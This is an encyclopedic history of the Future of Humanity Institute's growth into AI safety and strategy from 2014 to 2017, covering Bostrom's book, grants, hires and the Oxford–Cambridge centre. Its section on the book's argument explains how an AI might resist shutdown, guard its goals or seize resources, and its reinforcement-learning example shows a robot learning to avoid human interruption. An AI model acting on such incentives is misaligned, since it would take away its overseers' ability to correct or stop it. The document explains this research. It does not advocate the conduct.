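# The Future of Humanity Institute's expansion into AI safety and AI strategy, 2014–2017

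## The institute up to the publication of Superintelligence

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects, including threats to its survival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and led it until it closed in April 2024. In the summer of 2014 he published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, a bestseller about what could happen if people built machines far more capable than themselves. After the book, FHI gained new funders and staff, and by the end of 2017 it had grown from a small group of generalists around Bostrom into an institute with its own researchers in machine learning and public policy.

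FHI's first funding came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and writer on the future. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, which Ough (2025) describes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* as the university's largest gift up to then. A small part of it paid for a few people at FHI for three years. The gift also set up what is now the Oxford Martin School, which supports research across disciplines. FHI belonged to both the School and the Faculty of Philosophy. The School wanted work that could have an effect outside the university. Faculty members sat on the panels that appointed FHI's staff, so candidates had to make sense to them.

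FHI stayed small for years. Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first recruits, counts three salaried researchers besides the director in the early period (*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, 2024). The Martin School provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year, and another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014. The reinsurance company Amlin then paid for a separate project on risk in the insurance business. The American charity evaluator GiveWell put FHI's annual budget at about $1 million in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, written after *Superintelligence* appeared.

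AI was a minor part of FHI's early work. Its first large project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of using drugs and other technology to improve human abilities. Sandberg and Bostrom also wrote a roadmap for whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain's structure into software, and in 2008 Bostrom co-edited a volume on global catastrophes. The group had produced 40 journal papers by July 2007, though Sandberg concedes that some of this work was done more to meet the terms of grants than to answer questions the researchers cared about.

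### The turn to artificial intelligence

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks, meaning risks that could kill off humanity or permanently ruin its potential. He planned one chapter on AI, but it grew until it displaced the rest of the book and became *Superintelligence*. Around the same time, the work on human enhancement was winding down. The academic debate had settled into fixed positions, and Bostrom's group had come to think that AI and global catastrophes mattered more.

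The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) held its first conference explicitly about AI, the Winter Intelligence Conference, on 14–17 January 2011. Sandberg dates the institute's change of direction to this event. FHI still gave the opening day to a symposium on the unity of consciousness, but Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave a talk, and participants received an early manuscript of Bostrom's book. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011), a technical report, presents the results of an informal poll of the participants on when machines would reach human-level intelligence.

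An "AGI study group" at FHI discussed Bostrom's drafts of *Superintelligence* as he wrote them, which led to separate papers. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's.) FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on the technical side of AI safety. Armstrong had already written an FHI report in 2010 on "utility indifference", a way of designing a system so that it gives no weight to certain facts. In 2012 he, Sandberg and Bostrom published a paper on keeping an AI isolated and using it only to answer questions. Both ideas were attempts to solve what became the book's central problem.

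In December 2012 FHI organised a conference on the impacts and risks of AGI, jointly with the AGI research community's annual conference (Müller 2014, *Risks of general artificial intelligence*). In September 2013 it hosted another on the philosophy and theory of AI, where the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the keynote. By mid-2014 FHI had a manuscript, two technical researchers and many contacts in the field. It had no machine learning group, and nobody had yet built a programme on how governments should deal with AI.

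### The argument of the book

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. His argument that one could be dangerous even if nobody builds it to do harm begins with two claims he had defended in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), before the book came out.

Bostrom's first claim, which he named the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A very capable machine's only final goal might therefore be to count the grains of sand on a beach or to compute the digits of pi for ever. He allows some marginal exceptions. For instance, a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a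 mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom argues that an agent could be excellent at planning while lacking whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts. This answers the objection that a mind that intelligent would see that counting sand is pointless, or would discover what morality requires and act on it. His argument is compatible with the existence of moral facts, and even with the view that whoever fully grasps them must be moved by them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, and his planning determines how much effect he has on the world.

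The thesis is only about what is possible. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a reading of the book on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, points out that Bostrom relies on the claim that a superintelligence *could* have stable and overwhelming final goals. This leaves open whether the systems that people actually build will have such goals. On likelihood, Bostrom does add that it would be easier to give a machine a simple goal like counting sand than anything resembling human values.

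His other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals will probably pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these are useful for almost any purpose. One is survival. An agent whose goal lies some way in the future can usually do more for it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own existence. Another is keeping its goals unchanged, because an agent that acquires new goals will stop working for its present ones. A third is acquiring resources, which Bostrom illustrates with his best-known example. A system that can improve itself is given the task of raising a paperclip factory's output, and it turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories, without needing any hostility to people.

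According to Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), Bostrom's two theses together imply that an AI working towards its goal would find means that are not benign. The claim describes a tendency, and Bostrom lists cases in which an agent would deliberately change its own goals, for example to make a promise that others can trust. It also assumes that the system is an agent with goals about the future. Eric Drexler, an engineer and a colleague of Bostrom's at FHI, challenged this assumption in a 2019 report. He argued that many uses of very advanced AI have little need for a goal-directed agent, and that a collection of separate AI services could deliver much of the benefit with less risk. This seems a more serious objection than the reply from morality, because it casts doubt on how often Bostrom's theses apply even if both are true.

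If both theses apply, the designers face what Bostrom calls the control problem, which is how to make sure that a superintelligence does what they intend. People ordinarily switch off a faulty machine and repair it, but a superintelligence with the wrong goal would have reasons to prevent both. The designers would therefore have to solve the problem before the machine became powerful. Bostrom illustrates this with a fable, left unfinished, in which some sparrows go looking for an owl's egg, hoping to raise an owl that will help them build nests, and ignore the one sparrow who wants to learn how to tame owls first.

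The faster an AI system passes from human level to far beyond it, the less time people would have to make corrections. In *The Road Ahead*, his slides for a talk, Bostrom distinguishes a fast transition of minutes, hours or days from an intermediate one of months or years and a slow one of decades or centuries. People could learn from failures during a slow transition, but in a fast one they might be unable to recover from the first serious mistake.

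Even a known solution might go unused, because several projects could be competing to build the first such system. Safety work takes time and money. If the winner stands to gain an overwhelming advantage, each project has a reason to skimp on precautions to avoid losing to a less careful rival, even if its leaders fully understand the danger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman later modelled this mathematically.

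### The objection that it was too early

At the time, machines of this kind seemed very far off, since most mainstream observers did not think AI was advancing quickly. Sandberg recalls that many AI practitioners also doubted that any real science could be done on the safety of systems that nobody knew how to build.

FHI responded partly with surveys to doubts about how far off human-level AI was. Sandberg's blog post *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011) gives the medians from the poll at the Winter Intelligence Conference: a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2150. Bostrom's slides pool the answers of four later groups and give 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the same probabilities. These numbers show that quite a few people who thought about AI expected it within a lifetime, but they are weak evidence about when it would arrive.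 The 2011 respondents had all chosen to come to an FHI conference on intelligence, and Sandberg noted in *What if we succeed*, slides for a major AI conference in 2013, that amateurs and experts were about equally good at predicting AI.

That remark undercuts the surveys, but it also supplies a better answer. If nobody can predict the date, nobody can safely say it is distant. Sandberg told an Oxford audience in February 2014 that an AI revolution could "creep up on us", in the words of the Oxford Martin School's *An artificial intelligence revolution could creep up on us* (2014). In his 2013 slides, he called the safety problem hard and understudied, and the possible outcome "potentially terminal". Such a problem is worth starting on early even if the chance of needing a solution soon is modest.

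Practitioners still doubted that there was anything useful to do yet, and if there wasn't, an early start would be worth little. No survey could settle that. FHI's members began attending AI conferences and publishing at them, partly out of interest and partly to show that the subject could produce results other computer scientists would accept. In mid-2014 they had few such results. Sandberg's list of work on controlling AI has two items from before *Superintelligence*, an FHI report and an article in the journal *Minds and Machines*. The first AI conference paper on the list is a workshop paper from 2015.

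### AI safety, AI strategy and reinforcement learning

FHI came to divide its AI work into two areas, which correspond roughly to the control problem and the problem of competing projects. FHI's *Annual Review 2016* lists them separately, and an FHI quarterly update (2017) defines them. *AI safety* meant research on "computer science techniques for building safer artificially intelligent systems". *AI strategy* meant research on how geopolitics, the institutions that govern AI and broader strategic trends would affect the development of advanced AI. For example, designing a robot that accepts an off switch is AI safety, while studying whether rival laboratories would choose to install the switch is AI strategy.

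Much of the safety work used reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. For example, a cleaning robot might start in the second room from the left in a row of four. The first room has a small pile of dust, the third is clean, and the fourth has a large pile. The robot is the *agent*, the room it occupies is the *state*, and its possible *actions* are to go left or right. After each action it receives a number, the *reward*: 5 for reaching the small pile, 10 for the large one and 0 for entering a clean room. A run ends when the robot reaches either pile.

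The large pile is worth more but takes two steps to reach. A *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, fixes how much less a delayed reward counts. The agent tries to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. With γ = 0.9, going left from the start yields 5 and going right yields 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so right is better. With γ = 0.4 the trip to the right is worth only 4, and the small pile wins.

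A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. The *value* of a state under a policy is the discounted total reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. With γ = 0.9, the starting room has a value of 5 under "always go left" and 9 under "always go right". Training is a search for the policy with the highest value.

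The robot starts without these numbers. In one common method, it keeps an estimate for every action in every state, beginning at 0. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it just took part of the way (say half) towards the reward it received plus γ times the best estimate for the room it has entered. If it goes left first, its estimate for "left" rises to 2.5 while "right" stays at 0. If it always chose the action with the higher estimate, it would never find the large pile, so it has to try other actions now and then, which researchers call exploration. The first trip to the right raises only the estimate for the last step, from 0 to 5. On the second trip, the starting room's estimate for "right" moves halfway towards 0.9 × 5, to 2.25. With enough trips, the starting room's estimates for "left" and "right" approach 5 and 9.

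Now suppose a person stops the robot in the clean room on half of its trips to the right, ending the run with no reward. Going right is then worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 on average, which is less than 5, so the robot learns to go left. It learns to avoid the room where people interrupt it just from the rewards, without any concept of being switched off or any planning about it.

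## How money and staff grew between 2014 and 2017

FHI needed people trained in machine learning to study problems like the interrupted robot, and people who understood politics to study competition between laboratories. It had few of either in mid-2014, and the money from its largest funder was about to end. The Oxford Martin School supported FHI until 2015, according to the School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018).

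Until then FHI's funding had come mainly from three sources. Sandberg puts the Martin School's share at 60%, with 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. Amlin gave £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016, and private individuals gave £760,000 before 2016. Sandberg gives this split for 2005–2016, but the shares add up to 100% without two large awards that FHI won in 2015, so they fit only the older funding. The older funding came to a little over £4 million in about ten years.

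Some of this money funded work outside FHI's own interests. Amlin wanted to know whether many insurers could fail together because they relied on the same few models of catastrophe risk. The work led to a scoring system for this danger in 2015. Sandberg calls the project useful but not a natural fit, and FHI later passed the research to a collaboration with another Oxford institute.

### The new grants

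FHI's funding rose substantially after *Superintelligence*. The table below lists the main grants, with several dates taken from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. The two American funders were the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that ran a grant programme for AI safety research in 2015, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that helped fund that programme.

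| Date | Giver | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2012 | Alexander Tamas | Not stated | A fellowship on machine superintelligence, later an initiative on AI safety |
| July 2015 | FLI | $1.8 million in all | A research centre shared with Cambridge ($1.5 million); Owain Evans's work on inferring human values ($227,212) |
| September 2015 | European Research Council | €2 million | Decision-making under radical uncertainty |
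| 2016 | Leverhulme Trust | FHI's share not stated | The new Centre for the Future of Intelligence, based at Cambridge |
| July–September 2016 | Luke Ding | One salary for five years, and a second for four if needed | A proposed Institute for Effective Altruism |
| September 2016 | Open Philanthropy | £88,922 ($115,652) | Hiring Piers Millett to work on biosecurity |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1,620,452 ($1,995,425) | General support |

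Tamas, a technology investor, began funding FHI before Bostrom's book came out. In January 2012, FHI advertised a three-year Alexander Tamas Research Fellowship on the future of machine intelligence (ISPR Presence News, *Job*, 2012). Daniel Dewey still held it three years later, and by 2016 Stuart Armstrong and Evans were fellows of an Alexander Tamas Initiative. Sandberg's list of funders gives no sum for Tamas. It includes £225,000 from an unnamed private donor to the programme that hosted the fellowship, but does not identify that donor as Tamas.

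Bostrom's and Evans's awards from FLI add up to $1.73 million, slightly less than the $1.8 million that Sandberg gives as the total for FHI's researchers. Evans shared his award with Andreas Stuhlmüller, so FHI may not have spent all of it.

Bostrom won the European grant, which Timelines Wiki describes as money for AI safety. But Sandberg says the project looked for a better guide to decisions under deep uncertainty than the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back from actions that might do serious harm. Such a guide could apply to AI, but also to many other things. FHI therefore did not pay for its expansion with AI money alone, even though AI had made it famous.

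FHI's own documents give two figures for Open Philanthropy's support in 2017, about £1.6 million and about £1.7 million. The larger figure includes an earlier grant of £88,922 for Millett, which FHI announced alongside the general support. The two grants total £1,709,374.

### Arrivals and departures

The next table shows the main changes among researchers and research managers. A dash means the person was still at FHI in the third quarter of 2017.

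| Name | Role at FHI | Arrived | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Dewey | Research fellow, AI safety | 2012 | After January 2015 |
| Nick Beckstead | Research fellow, long-term priorities | June 2013 | November 2014 |
| Owain Evans | Postdoctoral researcher, then research scientist, AI safety | 2015 | – |
| Ben Levinstein | Research fellow, philosophy | 2015 | 2016 |
| Feng Zhou | Research fellow, Amlin project | 2015 | 2016 |
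| Jan Leike | Machine learning research fellow | 2016 | 2016, to DeepMind |
| Miles Brundage | Policy research fellow | 2016 | – |
| Carrick Flynn | Research project manager | 2016 | – |
| Piers Millett | Senior research fellow, biosecurity | August 2016 | – |
| Allan Dafoe | Leader of the AI strategy team, on leave from Yale | Third quarter of 2017 | – |

Dewey's departure date is uncertain. He was still a fellow on 22 January 2015, when the Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015) described his part in drafting research priorities for AI.

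Evans (2020), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists a doctorate in philosophy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he had also spent two years as an assistant on a computing project. His time at FHI shows how the institute combined funding from several sources. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a page about his FLI grant, lists him as the FHI-Amlin Postdoctoral Research Fellow, a title from the insurance project. The Future of Humanity Institute called him a fellow of the Tamas Initiative in its 2016 review.

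Leike and Brundage arrived at the same time, as the first machine learning and policy fellows of the centre that FHI shared with Cambridge. Leike had written his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning. Brundage was still a doctoral student at Arizona State University, studying the social side of science and technology. Millett had been acting head of the United Nations unit that supports the treaty against biological weapons. Flynn had a law degree from Yale and, Bostrom later recalled, first came to FHI as a volunteer to help with "the lowest-level office tasks".

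Dafoe, an assistant professor of political science at Yale, had already worked with FHI as a research associate. According to FHI, he took a sabbatical year to join the group in person and organised its strategy team with Flynn. By then, Ben Garfinkel was researching international governance at FHI, and Jade Leung had joined as a doctoral student in international relations.

These changes strengthened FHI's work on AI strategy much more than its work on AI safety. By 2017 it had an AI strategy team, where previously it had none. On the technical side, Evans joined and Dewey left, while Leike joined but left within months. FHI's technical safety specialists in 2017 were therefore mainly Armstrong and Evans, instead of Armstrong and Dewey. Eric Drexler also worked on technical safety, but he had been around FHI since at least 2012. Most of the additional help with technical work came from interns,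 such as the three who joined Evans in the spring of 2017, and from collaborators elsewhere.

FHI also recruited two philosophers, William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, to set up the proposed Institute for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find out how people can do the most good. FHI reported that Ding had offered to pay MacAskill's full salary, and Greaves's if academic funders would not.

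FHI grew by one third in 2016, to about 24 people. This count includes support staff and research associates, some of whom had their main jobs elsewhere. Leike, for example, remained an associate after he moved to DeepMind.

The institute's costs rose too. GiveWell's earlier figure was about $1 million a year, or perhaps £650,000 at the time. By early 2017 the budget was about £1 million, and the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) expected to spend £1.3 million that year. It calculated that its money would last until early 2020 if it hired three more people and grew no further. The *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017) reported that it had also secured 50% more office space, to share with the Institute for Effective Altruism.

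### What the money changed and what held growth back

FHI's earlier funding had affected what its members worked on. Sandberg quotes someone who complained, when FHI was short of money, that without enough private funding "we have to chase academic funding pots" and so do less relevant work. This person also feared that private donors would see that work as a reason not to give.

Unrestricted money could break this circle, but FHI had very little of it before 2017. Each of the other grants in the table was tied to a project, a post or a centre. Even in March 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), most of FHI's money came from academic grants, which were large and arrived unpredictably. Sandberg's statement that generous, unrestricted funding left FHI free to choose its research can therefore apply only to the last months of the period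 and the years after it.

FHI planned to put £1 million of the 2017 grant into its reserves, raising them from £327,000 to £1.327 million, and to spend the rest on new junior staff. The old reserves would have covered about four months of spending at £1 million a year. The new reserves would cover about twelve months at the higher rate FHI expected. A year's reserves would let FHI offer someone a job before it knew whether a grant application had succeeded, and keep researchers on between grants. This was important because FHI often hired people for only two or three years.

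Money was only one of the limits on hiring. In 2015 the Future of Humanity Institute advertised a two-year fellowship in AI safety at £30,434 to £37,394 a year, on a university pay scale. Companies were investing heavily in the same field, and Google had paid £400 million for DeepMind in 2014. Leike's move to DeepMind fits the idea that FHI was losing a competition for talent, but it is a single case, and FHI gave no reason for it. None of the four other people whose destinations FHI announced in 2017 went to an AI company. One started a doctorate at Oxford, two joined sympathetic non-profits, and Niel Bowerman left for a project on how the US government makes decisions about AI. Leike's departure was still a loss, because he was the only machine learning researcher among the hires FHI named for 2016.

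Sandberg writes that university rules made it nearly impossible for FHI to hire senior people whose discipline belonged to a faculty other than philosophy, and that it struggled to appoint anyone without a conventional academic career. This was a serious handicap because FHI wanted computer scientists and policy specialists. Its short contracts were partly its own choice. Dismissing people was almost impossible at Oxford, so FHI used fixed terms to take chances on unusual candidates, and it offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them.

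Administration was also slow. FHI's staff once counted 308 emails between getting a small grant approved and being able to spend it. Sandberg dates this to the institute's final years, and the worst of the trouble came after 2017. The clearest evidence that money was not enough comes from 2018, when Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation Good Ventures promised FHI up to £13.3 million. Much of it remained unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy had little capacity to process new appointments and later froze hiring altogether.

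Some of the limits on growth came from within FHI. Many people applied for jobs there, but FHI's members often found the applicants' interests too narrow. Sandberg also concedes that the informal habits of a small group did not suit a larger one, and that FHI handled the change rather badly.

### Open Philanthropy's reasons and doubts

Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2017 grant for Open Philanthropy, based much of his case on Bostrom. He considered Bostrom a particularly original thinker about AI and global catastrophes, and thought *Superintelligence* was the best strategic analysis so far of the risks from advanced AI. He also praised the breadth and philosophical skill of FHI's other researchers, and valued their work with DeepMind because it was a leading AI developer. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable record on the strategic questions, and liked that FHI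 could use the money immediately.

In its published account of the grant, Open Philanthropy raised specific doubts about FHI. Junior researchers worked with little senior guidance, and Open Philanthropy thought that more supervision might help them choose or carry out projects better. FHI also had little experience of policy work. Its technical knowledge of machine learning and biotechnology was "somewhat limited", which could damage its credibility and lead it to miss important points. Open Philanthropy hoped that recent and planned hires would help fill these technical gaps.

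The most serious doubt was about Bostrom. Open Philanthropy believed that he was responsible for a substantial fraction of FHI's most important work, that his own research already had funding, and that he spent little time guiding junior staff. Additional money might therefore achieve much less than earlier funding had. This is hard to reconcile with Beckstead's hope that the grant would increase Bostrom's output, which makes sense only if a bigger staff or a more secure budget would free more of his time. The grant page does not explain how either would do so.

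The grant is easier to understand as a bet on people FHI had not yet hired. Open Philanthropy had thought FHI lacked policy experience, and it later noted that its early grants had helped pay for part of the Governance of AI Program, which Dafoe led.

### Did like-minded donors set the agenda?

One objection to this way of funding research is that a few donors who already share a worldview can decide which questions researchers across a whole field study. The 2017 grant gives this objection some support. Open Philanthropy counted "values aligned with effective altruism" among the strengths of FHI's researchers, and said the grant also served its interest in growing the effective altruism community. Beckstead had been a research fellow at FHI until November 2014. Open Philanthropy had also helped to fund FLI's programme, so its money reached FHI both directly and through FLI. An academic funder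 would normally have the proposal assessed by reviewers with less of a stake in the outcome.

Donors were paying for an agenda that FHI already had. Several years before any of these grants, Bostrom's chapter on AI had begun to outgrow its book, and FHI had hired Armstrong and Dewey by 2012. FHI also influenced donors. In its submission to REF 2021, the British government's assessment of university research, Oxford credited FHI's work with helping to make AI safety a cause that philanthropists fund. In 2016, FHI's staff drew up a list of "top funding ideas" and presented it to a large foundation, some major donors and a government agency, and some of the ideas were adopted.

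FHI's members could add that academic funders had also shaped the agenda, in their view for the worse. General support gave them more freedom than a grant for a named project would have. In early 2017 they also still had money from the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust and several individuals, so no single donor could dictate to them.

None of this fully answers a milder version of the objection. A donor doesn't need to give instructions if it can pick a group that already agrees with it, and a group that has persuaded its donors may hear little disagreement from them. Biosecurity is the clearest case of FHI's growth matching a donor's priorities. Open Philanthropy saw a lack of biosecurity expertise as a key gap in FHI's staff and paid for Millett to fill it. By 2017 FHI listed biological risk as one of its four research areas, though it may well have wanted this anyway.

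The evidence suggests that for most of 2014 to 2017, donors helped FHI do more of the work it had already chosen. The worry about dependence is more justified from March 2017, when a single grant exceeded the institute's expected spending for the year, and still more so after the 2018 gift.

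## The research centre shared by Oxford and Cambridge

FHI's largest AI grant of 2015 paid for the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre (SAIRC), a joint venture with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. CSER studies threats to humanity's future, including disease, war and new technology. Bostrom proposed SAIRC as a place to work out public policy for superintelligence well before anyone could build it. Unlike most of FHI's donors, FLI had itself decided it wanted a centre for AI policy, and it held a competition to find one.

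### A conference, a gift and a competition

The competition grew out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. AI researchers from universities and companies met economists, lawyers and people who worked on AI safety. FLI admitted no journalists, and according to its *AI conference* (2015), nobody could pass on another participant's remarks without permission.

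Many of FHI's researchers attended the conference, and Bostrom gave a talk on the safety of superintelligence. Soon afterwards FLI published an open letter calling for research on how to make AI "robust and beneficial", and attached a list of research priorities. FHI's Daniel Dewey had drafted both with Stuart Russell and FLI's president, Max Tegmark. More than 5,000 people had signed the letter by the time FHI reported on the conference.

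Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had also been in San Juan. The agreement among leading AI researchers persuaded him to give FLI $10 million for a research programme. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk announced this on 15 January in *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015). A week later FLI invited proposals for about the first $6 million.

Most of the awards would go to small teams, in sums of roughly $100,000 to $500,000. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also offered between $500,000 and $1.5 million for setting up a research centre on AI policy, including forecasting. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) lists questions for such a centre, including which kinds of policy are worth studying, such as binding regulations or industry guidelines, and rules for software or for hardware. The centre would also ask how to judge a policy, for example by whether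 compliance could be checked or whether the policy would hold back useful technology. It would then compare policies by these criteria, which FLI expected to be most of the work because it required detailed forecasts of how AI would develop under each policy.

Nearly 300 applicants responded. FLI asked the more promising ones for full proposals, sent these to anonymous expert reviewers, and convened a panel in June to choose the winners. FLI had to spend Musk's money at a rate of $2 million a year for three years, so a one-year project would use up some of the first year's money and leave money for the later years idle. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, partly to get round this problem and partly because good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded.

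On 1 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced awards of about $7 million to 37 teams. According to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Bostrom's centre received $1.5 million, the largest award and the only one for a centre. That was about a fifth of the total, close to the share FLI had said it expected to spend on policy. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) mentions smaller awards to two FHI researchers, Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt. Cotton-Barratt's award may explain why Sandberg's figure of $1.8 million for FHI's awards is higher than the sum of Bostrom's and Evans's.

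The winners had close ties to the organisers. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, had co-founded both FLI and CSER and had paid for the Puerto Rico conference. Musk was an adviser to CSER. Dewey had helped draft the research priorities that FLI recommended to applicants as a guide. These ties do not show that the panel favoured Bostrom, and few other groups had worked on long-term AI policy. Open Philanthropy's staff, who saw every proposal and attended the panel's meeting, thought the panel had chosen on quality, without undue preference for existing AI safety groups. But Open Philanthropy had helped fund the programme, and FLI's staff read its account before publication. The rejected proposals are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them offered a better plan for a centre.

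### What Bostrom promised

In the 190-word published summary of the winning proposal, Bostrom said he would create a centre to develop policies that "governments, industry leaders, and others" could adopt to reduce the risks of AI and increase its benefits in the longer term. He saw danger both in the unprecedented power of the technology itself and in "bad actors" such as irresponsible governments.

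He cited nuclear fission to argue for starting early. Policy for earlier powerful technologies had often come after they were in use, he said, which had created catastrophic risks. Strategies for keeping superintelligence safe might take decades to put into practice, so people had to develop them before general-purpose AI overtook human abilities. He called the centre "a step change in technology policy" because it would "formulate, analyze, and test" approaches to a technology that did not yet exist.

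The word "test" was ambitious, because nobody can run a trial of a policy for superintelligence the way a government can try out a new traffic rule in one city and count the accidents. Researchers can only approximate a trial, and SAIRC's did so by building mathematical models of how companies and states might behave and by studying how people handled earlier technologies. These methods can expose a bad argument or suggest an overlooked danger, but they cannot show that a policy would work.

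The centre's remit also widened almost immediately to include technical research. The proposal in the Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* covers only policy, as FLI's rules for centres required. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes a grant for "policy and technical research", and the centre's name no longer included the word "policy" by the time of the award. One of its first three vacancies was for a technical researcher.

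### How separate the centre was

Bostrom led SAIRC in Oxford and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, led it in Cambridge. They began recruiting in December 2015. *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!* (Conn, 2015) lists three SAIRC fellowships, with applications due on 6 January 2016.

The technical fellow would look for better solutions to the control problem. Someone with a strong background in machine learning or mathematics could apply without any experience of AI safety. The policy fellow would assess the social and strategic effects of future technologies and how governments and others might respond. A third fellow, for AI strategy, would study technologies that seemed feasible but were not yet fully developed, and how they could affect the development of AI.

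All three posts were at FHI, and candidates applied through Oxford's recruitment website. Leike took the technical post and Brundage took the policy post, but the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) did not name a strategy fellow in its updates for that year. Only Brundage remained after Leike left.

The grant of about £1 million was large for FHI but small for an independent centre. If Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh spread it evenly over the three years the Future of Life Institute (FLI) allowed, they had about £330,000 a year, or a third of FHI's annual budget in early 2017. FLI limited universities' overhead charges to 15%, so most of the grant could go to research. It also let centres pass money to other institutions, which it discouraged for ordinary projects, so Oxford could share the grant with Cambridge. FLI's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) adds that renewal each year depended on a satisfactory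 progress report.

UNSW, an Australian university, lists SAIRC beside FHI and CSER as if it were a third institution. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, expected it to be an extension of existing bodies. MIRI's description fits the facts better. SAIRC had a name and two directors, but its known staff worked at FHI, and FHI researchers wrote all three of the publications that it reported to FLI. For Oxford, the grant was mainly a budget for AI research at FHI. In its announcement, the University of Oxford emphasised FHI's growth, claiming that the money would make FHI the world's largest institute working on smarter-than-human AI. That claim mainly reflects how small the field was, since FHI had about 18 people at the end of 2015, including support staff and associates.

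Some accounts date SAIRC to 2015 and others to 2016, probably because it had no clear institutional beginning. FLI announced the award in July 2015, and the grant period began that September, but the first fellows arrived in 2016.

Cambridge soon had a much larger AI centre of its own. On 3 December 2015 the university announced £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The money would last ten years, so the new centre could spend about three times as much a year as SAIRC. The philosopher Huw Price and the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani led it from Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) describes branches at three other universities, led by Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Russell at the University of California, Berkeley.

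The Leverhulme centre had a broader subject than SAIRC. Its founders wanted to study the long-term risks of very capable AI, but also different kinds of intelligence and nearer-term problems such as autonomous weapons. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) explains that CSER and another Cambridge research centre developed the proposal, and that the new centre would be independent but work closely with SAIRC.

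In its report to FLI, SAIRC nevertheless listed the Leverhulme centre among its ongoing projects, as something that would "greatly leverage" its work over the next decade. Some people were certainly involved in both, but SAIRC's grant period had begun only three months before the Leverhulme award, and SAIRC had not yet hired its first fellows. It must have had little influence on the winning proposal, so the new centre is better evidence of what CSER could achieve than of what FLI's grant had achieved.

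### The workshops of May 2016

SAIRC held its first two workshops in Oxford in May 2016. Ten members of MIRI came from California for a week on "The Control Problem in AI". They and their hosts discussed both technical work and strategy, including how to give advanced machine learning systems the right values, how much AI matters compared with other threats to humanity's survival, and what part governments should play. They also considered whether countries could build AGI together, as they had built the International Space Station.

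CSER joined FHI for the other workshop, a four-day meeting called "Policies for Responsible AI Development". This was closer to what Bostrom had promised. Participants worked in groups on risk classification, international governance and surveillance. They also looked for ways donors could reduce existential risk. That topic was relevant to the two institutes, which depended on grants, but it had little to do with government policy.

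The workshops brought together people who already took the problem seriously. This could help a new field agree on its questions, but it was a poor test of whether officials or company executives would accept the answers. In February 2017, SAIRC invited a wider group, including people from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to a workshop on the malicious use of AI.

### The first year's results

FLI's public record of the grant is the page *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016), dated September 2016, a year into the grant period. It lists three publications, all from April 2016. Bostrom's paper on openness in AI development fits the proposal well, since it deals with competition between developers and ways AI development could go wrong. The connection between the proposal and the other two publications needs more explanation.

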